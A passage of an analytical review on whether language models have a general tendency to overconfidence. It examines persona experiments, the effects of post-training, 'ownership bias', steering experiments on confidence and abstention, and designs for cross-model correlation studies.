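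They also conclude that models adjust their confidence to difficulty less than people do. In Moore and Healy's experiment, people's average score fell by 8.2 points out of 10 between the easy and the hard quizzes, and their estimates fell by 7.1. On two sets of 100 open-ended questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74% on the easier set to 31% on the harder one, but its stated confidence rose from 77% to 87%. When it only estimated how many it could answer, its confidence fell from 75% to 25%, while its accuracy when it answered them in a separate prompt fell from 74% to 36%. On the harder questions, GPT-4o was therefore overconfident by 56 points with the first method and underconfident by 11 with the second.

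The comparison with people is rough because Moore and Healy's questions were not available, so the models answered different ones. But Michael and colleagues later found that newer models also adjust too little, though this tendency is much weaker in reasoning models.

In the first of two kinds of persona experiment, a model answered questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople. These estimates are weak evidence of the model's confidence in itself, because it was asked how many questions a person called "A" could answer, and a real expert probably would do better. Xu and colleagues call the high estimates for experts overplacement, but under Moore and Healy's formula, which subtracts in the opposite direction, rating someone else too highly counts as underplacement.

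The second kind is more informative because the prompt gave the model an identity, such as a Hispanic woman in a certain age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude tended to underestimate their scores in all these roles, and more so as women than as men. GPT-4o's estimates varied little. Accuracy again stayed about the same, so the roles mainly affected stated confidence. The sizes of these effects appear only in charts, and the text is inconsistent about whether Asian personas raised or lowered confidence. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so researchers would need to repeat the test before applying the results to current models.

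If what is being measured is the model's weights, these results are evidence against a fixed level of overconfidence. There could still be a stable disposition, because the models could rank in the same order of overconfidence in every role. The study can't test this with only three main models.

### What post-training changes

Post-training could plausibly cause a general tendency to overconfidence because it affects everything a model later writes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested its effect on a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. They tested the post-trained version both with plain text and in the usual chat format, which labels the user's text and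 the assistant's text.

The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The researchers measured each model's confidence in all four options, not just its preferred one. They used the token probabilities of the option letters and three ways of asking about a particular option. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

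| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Post-training raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, and the chat format raised it further to 73%. Together they also increased calibration error for all six models on all four measures, and post-training accounted for most of the increase.

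The sum of a model's ratings shows the direction of these errors. Exactly one option in four is correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the totals averaged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method. Average confidence per option was about 50% to 79%. Only 25% of the options were correct, so this is overconfidence of about 25 to 54 percentage points. Ability can't explain this, because the correct average is 25% however much a model knows. But a habit of giving high ratings could explain it, as it could on a questionnaire.

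Post-training isn't the only cause, because the base models' stated percentages already had an average error of 39 points, perhaps partly because base models follow instructions poorly. Tao and colleagues reported the opposite result for Qwen3 models, whose calibration errors were lower after post-training. They measured confidence in the answer a model gave rather than in every option, so the two studies may have found different effects of the same training.

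"Post-training" also covers several methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which the systems that score a model's responses during training favoured confident responses, whether or not they were correct. Lee cites Xie and colleagues, who found that models were well calibrated after training on example answers but overconfident after training with rewards. Later models from the same company can also behave differently. In Lee's test, GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1, because the newer model was more accurate and less confident. A tendency that post-training creates may therefore not persist in the next version.

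### Whose answer it appears to be

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the chat format to change who seemed to have given an answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher its confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. All rows except the last are averages for the six models above.

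| Test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". If models mainly deferred to users, we would expect the opposite. On multiple-choice MMLU, the difference for a single model ranged from 1.5 points, when Llama 3.1 70B gave its confidence as a percentage, to 46.1 points, when Qwen3 30B gave its confidence in words.

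The proposed explanation is that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer. The multiple-choice experiment tests this only indirectly, because the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The two prompts for percentages also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the effect.

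The proposed correction is to copy a model's answer into a user's message before asking the model how confident it is. This needs no retraining, and on multiple-choice MMLU it lowered the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. The models were still overconfident. Their total confidence in the four options was between 135% and 243%, an average excess of about 9 to 36 points per option. Their confidence also generally didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either format. The correction may therefore work mostly by lowering every rating, which would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

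### Looking for a cause inside the model

Researchers can also look for a disposition in a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. They find a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then add or subtract it while the model runs, which is called steering. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the pattern probably helps cause that behaviour.

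In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it abstain less often, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied steering just after a model's answer, before the request for a confidence rating, and this still raised or lowered the rating. The model therefore seems to compute some of its confidence before the request, which counts against the view that it makes up a number when asked.

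Kumaran tested whether stated confidence and abstention have a common source. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a later prompt whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the ranking score used earlier. This could happen simply because the ratings and decisions both reflect the same rough estimate of the chance of being right. For the models tested without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median ranking score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a score of 0.49.

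Kumaran then examined Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it had answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining. From this activity, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain with a ranking score of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. Steering the model with an activity pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that it is correct.

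Kumaran's steering result is good evidence that two measures of confidence share a cause in at least one model. But it concerns which answers the model is more confident in, not how overconfident the model is overall. The same internal signal could be too high for history questions and too low for physics questions. Kumaran steered only one model, on one set of factual questions, so we don't know whether steering would shift confidence on other tasks.

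Mazzaccara and colleagues compared more forms of expression, again in a single model, Qwen3-4B. Strengthening 20 components of the model's activity made its sentences and answers less falsely certain but hardly changed its ratings. When they switched off the same components in stories that the model had handled correctly, it stopped expressing uncertainty altogether. Switching off the 20 components most specific to certainty had no effect. They infer that certainty is the model's default, supported by many general-purpose components, and that a small group of components has to override it for the model to express uncertainty.

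The override seems to work across languages. Strengthening the components found in English raised accuracy on the uncertain stories from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. However, the paper's claim that the components generalise to all three forms of expression is too strong, because they had little effect on the ratings. The model had given the top rating a probability of about 95% in the cases it got wrong, so a common cause may exist but be too weak to change the rating. Ratings may also depend on a separate tendency to choose the highest number.

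### Correlations across models

Steering shows what happens inside one model. To find out whether some models are generally more overconfident than others, researchers need to correlate scores from different tasks across many models. Few studies, if any, seem to have done this for overconfidence, but published results allow two small checks.

HaluEval and LifeEval are the two tests on which the eleven models of Michael and colleagues hardly differed in accuracy. The correlation between the models' overconfidence on the two tests is only 0.22. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4, whose results were at opposite extremes on the two tests, raises it to 0.73, which changes the result from almost no general tendency to a strong one.

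The second check uses the six post-trained models from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, in the chat format. Across these models, calibration error for confidence stated as a percentage correlates 0.70 with the error for confidence stated in words and 0.62 with the error for the probability assigned to "true". The errors for the last two measures correlate 0.33. The methods agree to some extent, but six models from three families are too few to rule out a true correlation of zero for any pair.

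A better study would test several dozen models, with no more than one or two from each family. It would need tasks on which the right level of confidence doesn't depend on ability. Models could rate all four options of unpublished questions, guess the results of random draws, and predict lifespans for which the odds are known. The models would express their confidence on each task as a percentage, in words, and through bets that offer the same prize for either choice. Researchers would also reverse some questions, vary the wording, and repeat each test.

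They could then divide the differences in overconfidence into four parts: $V_M$ for lasting differences between models, $V_{MT}$ for differences that depend on the task, $V_{ME}$ for differences that depend on the elicitation method, and $V_R$ for everything else. The expected correlation between two scores that share neither task nor method is

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MT} + V_{ME} + V_R}$$

Suppose the four parts make up 20%, 40%, 20% and 20% of the variance. Two scores from different tasks and methods will correlate 0.2. If both tasks use percentages, the correlation will be 0.4, because a habit of giving high or low percentages affects both scores. A researcher who used only percentages would therefore estimate the general tendency's share of the variance at twice its true value.

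Researchers could also test for a cause by giving copies of one base model different kinds of post-training. If post-training creates a general disposition, the copies that become more overconfident on one task should also become more overconfident on the others. Another test is to find a pattern of internal activity linked to overconfidence on one task, then steer the model by strengthening or weakening that pattern. If the disposition is general, this should change overconfidence on other tasks too.

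### A general tendency or a response to each prompt

The best evidence for a general tendency is that calibration worsened after post-training in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, however they measured confidence. In the steering experiments, internal activity related to confidence also affected whether a model abstained, so confidence is more than a number the model produces on request.

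The evidence that a model's responses depend on the prompt is at least as strong as the evidence for a stable tendency. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, post-training and the chat format together raised the average calibration error by 21 points, while moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's lowered it by 18. GPT-4o went from severe overconfidence to underconfidence when it no longer had to answer first. The models in Moon's study went from answering too often to answering too rarely after one line was added to the prompt.

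These two accounts are compatible if post-training determines how a model responds to different prompts. A model might reliably rate answers highly when they appear in its own turn and much lower when the same answers appear in a user's message. This pattern would be stable and have a cause inside the model, but no single number would describe it.

Post-training probably makes many models state too much confidence in ordinary chat. There is much less reason to think that each model has its own general level of overconfidence that would show up on any well-designed task. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had opposite results on two tests in which it had to state a probability.
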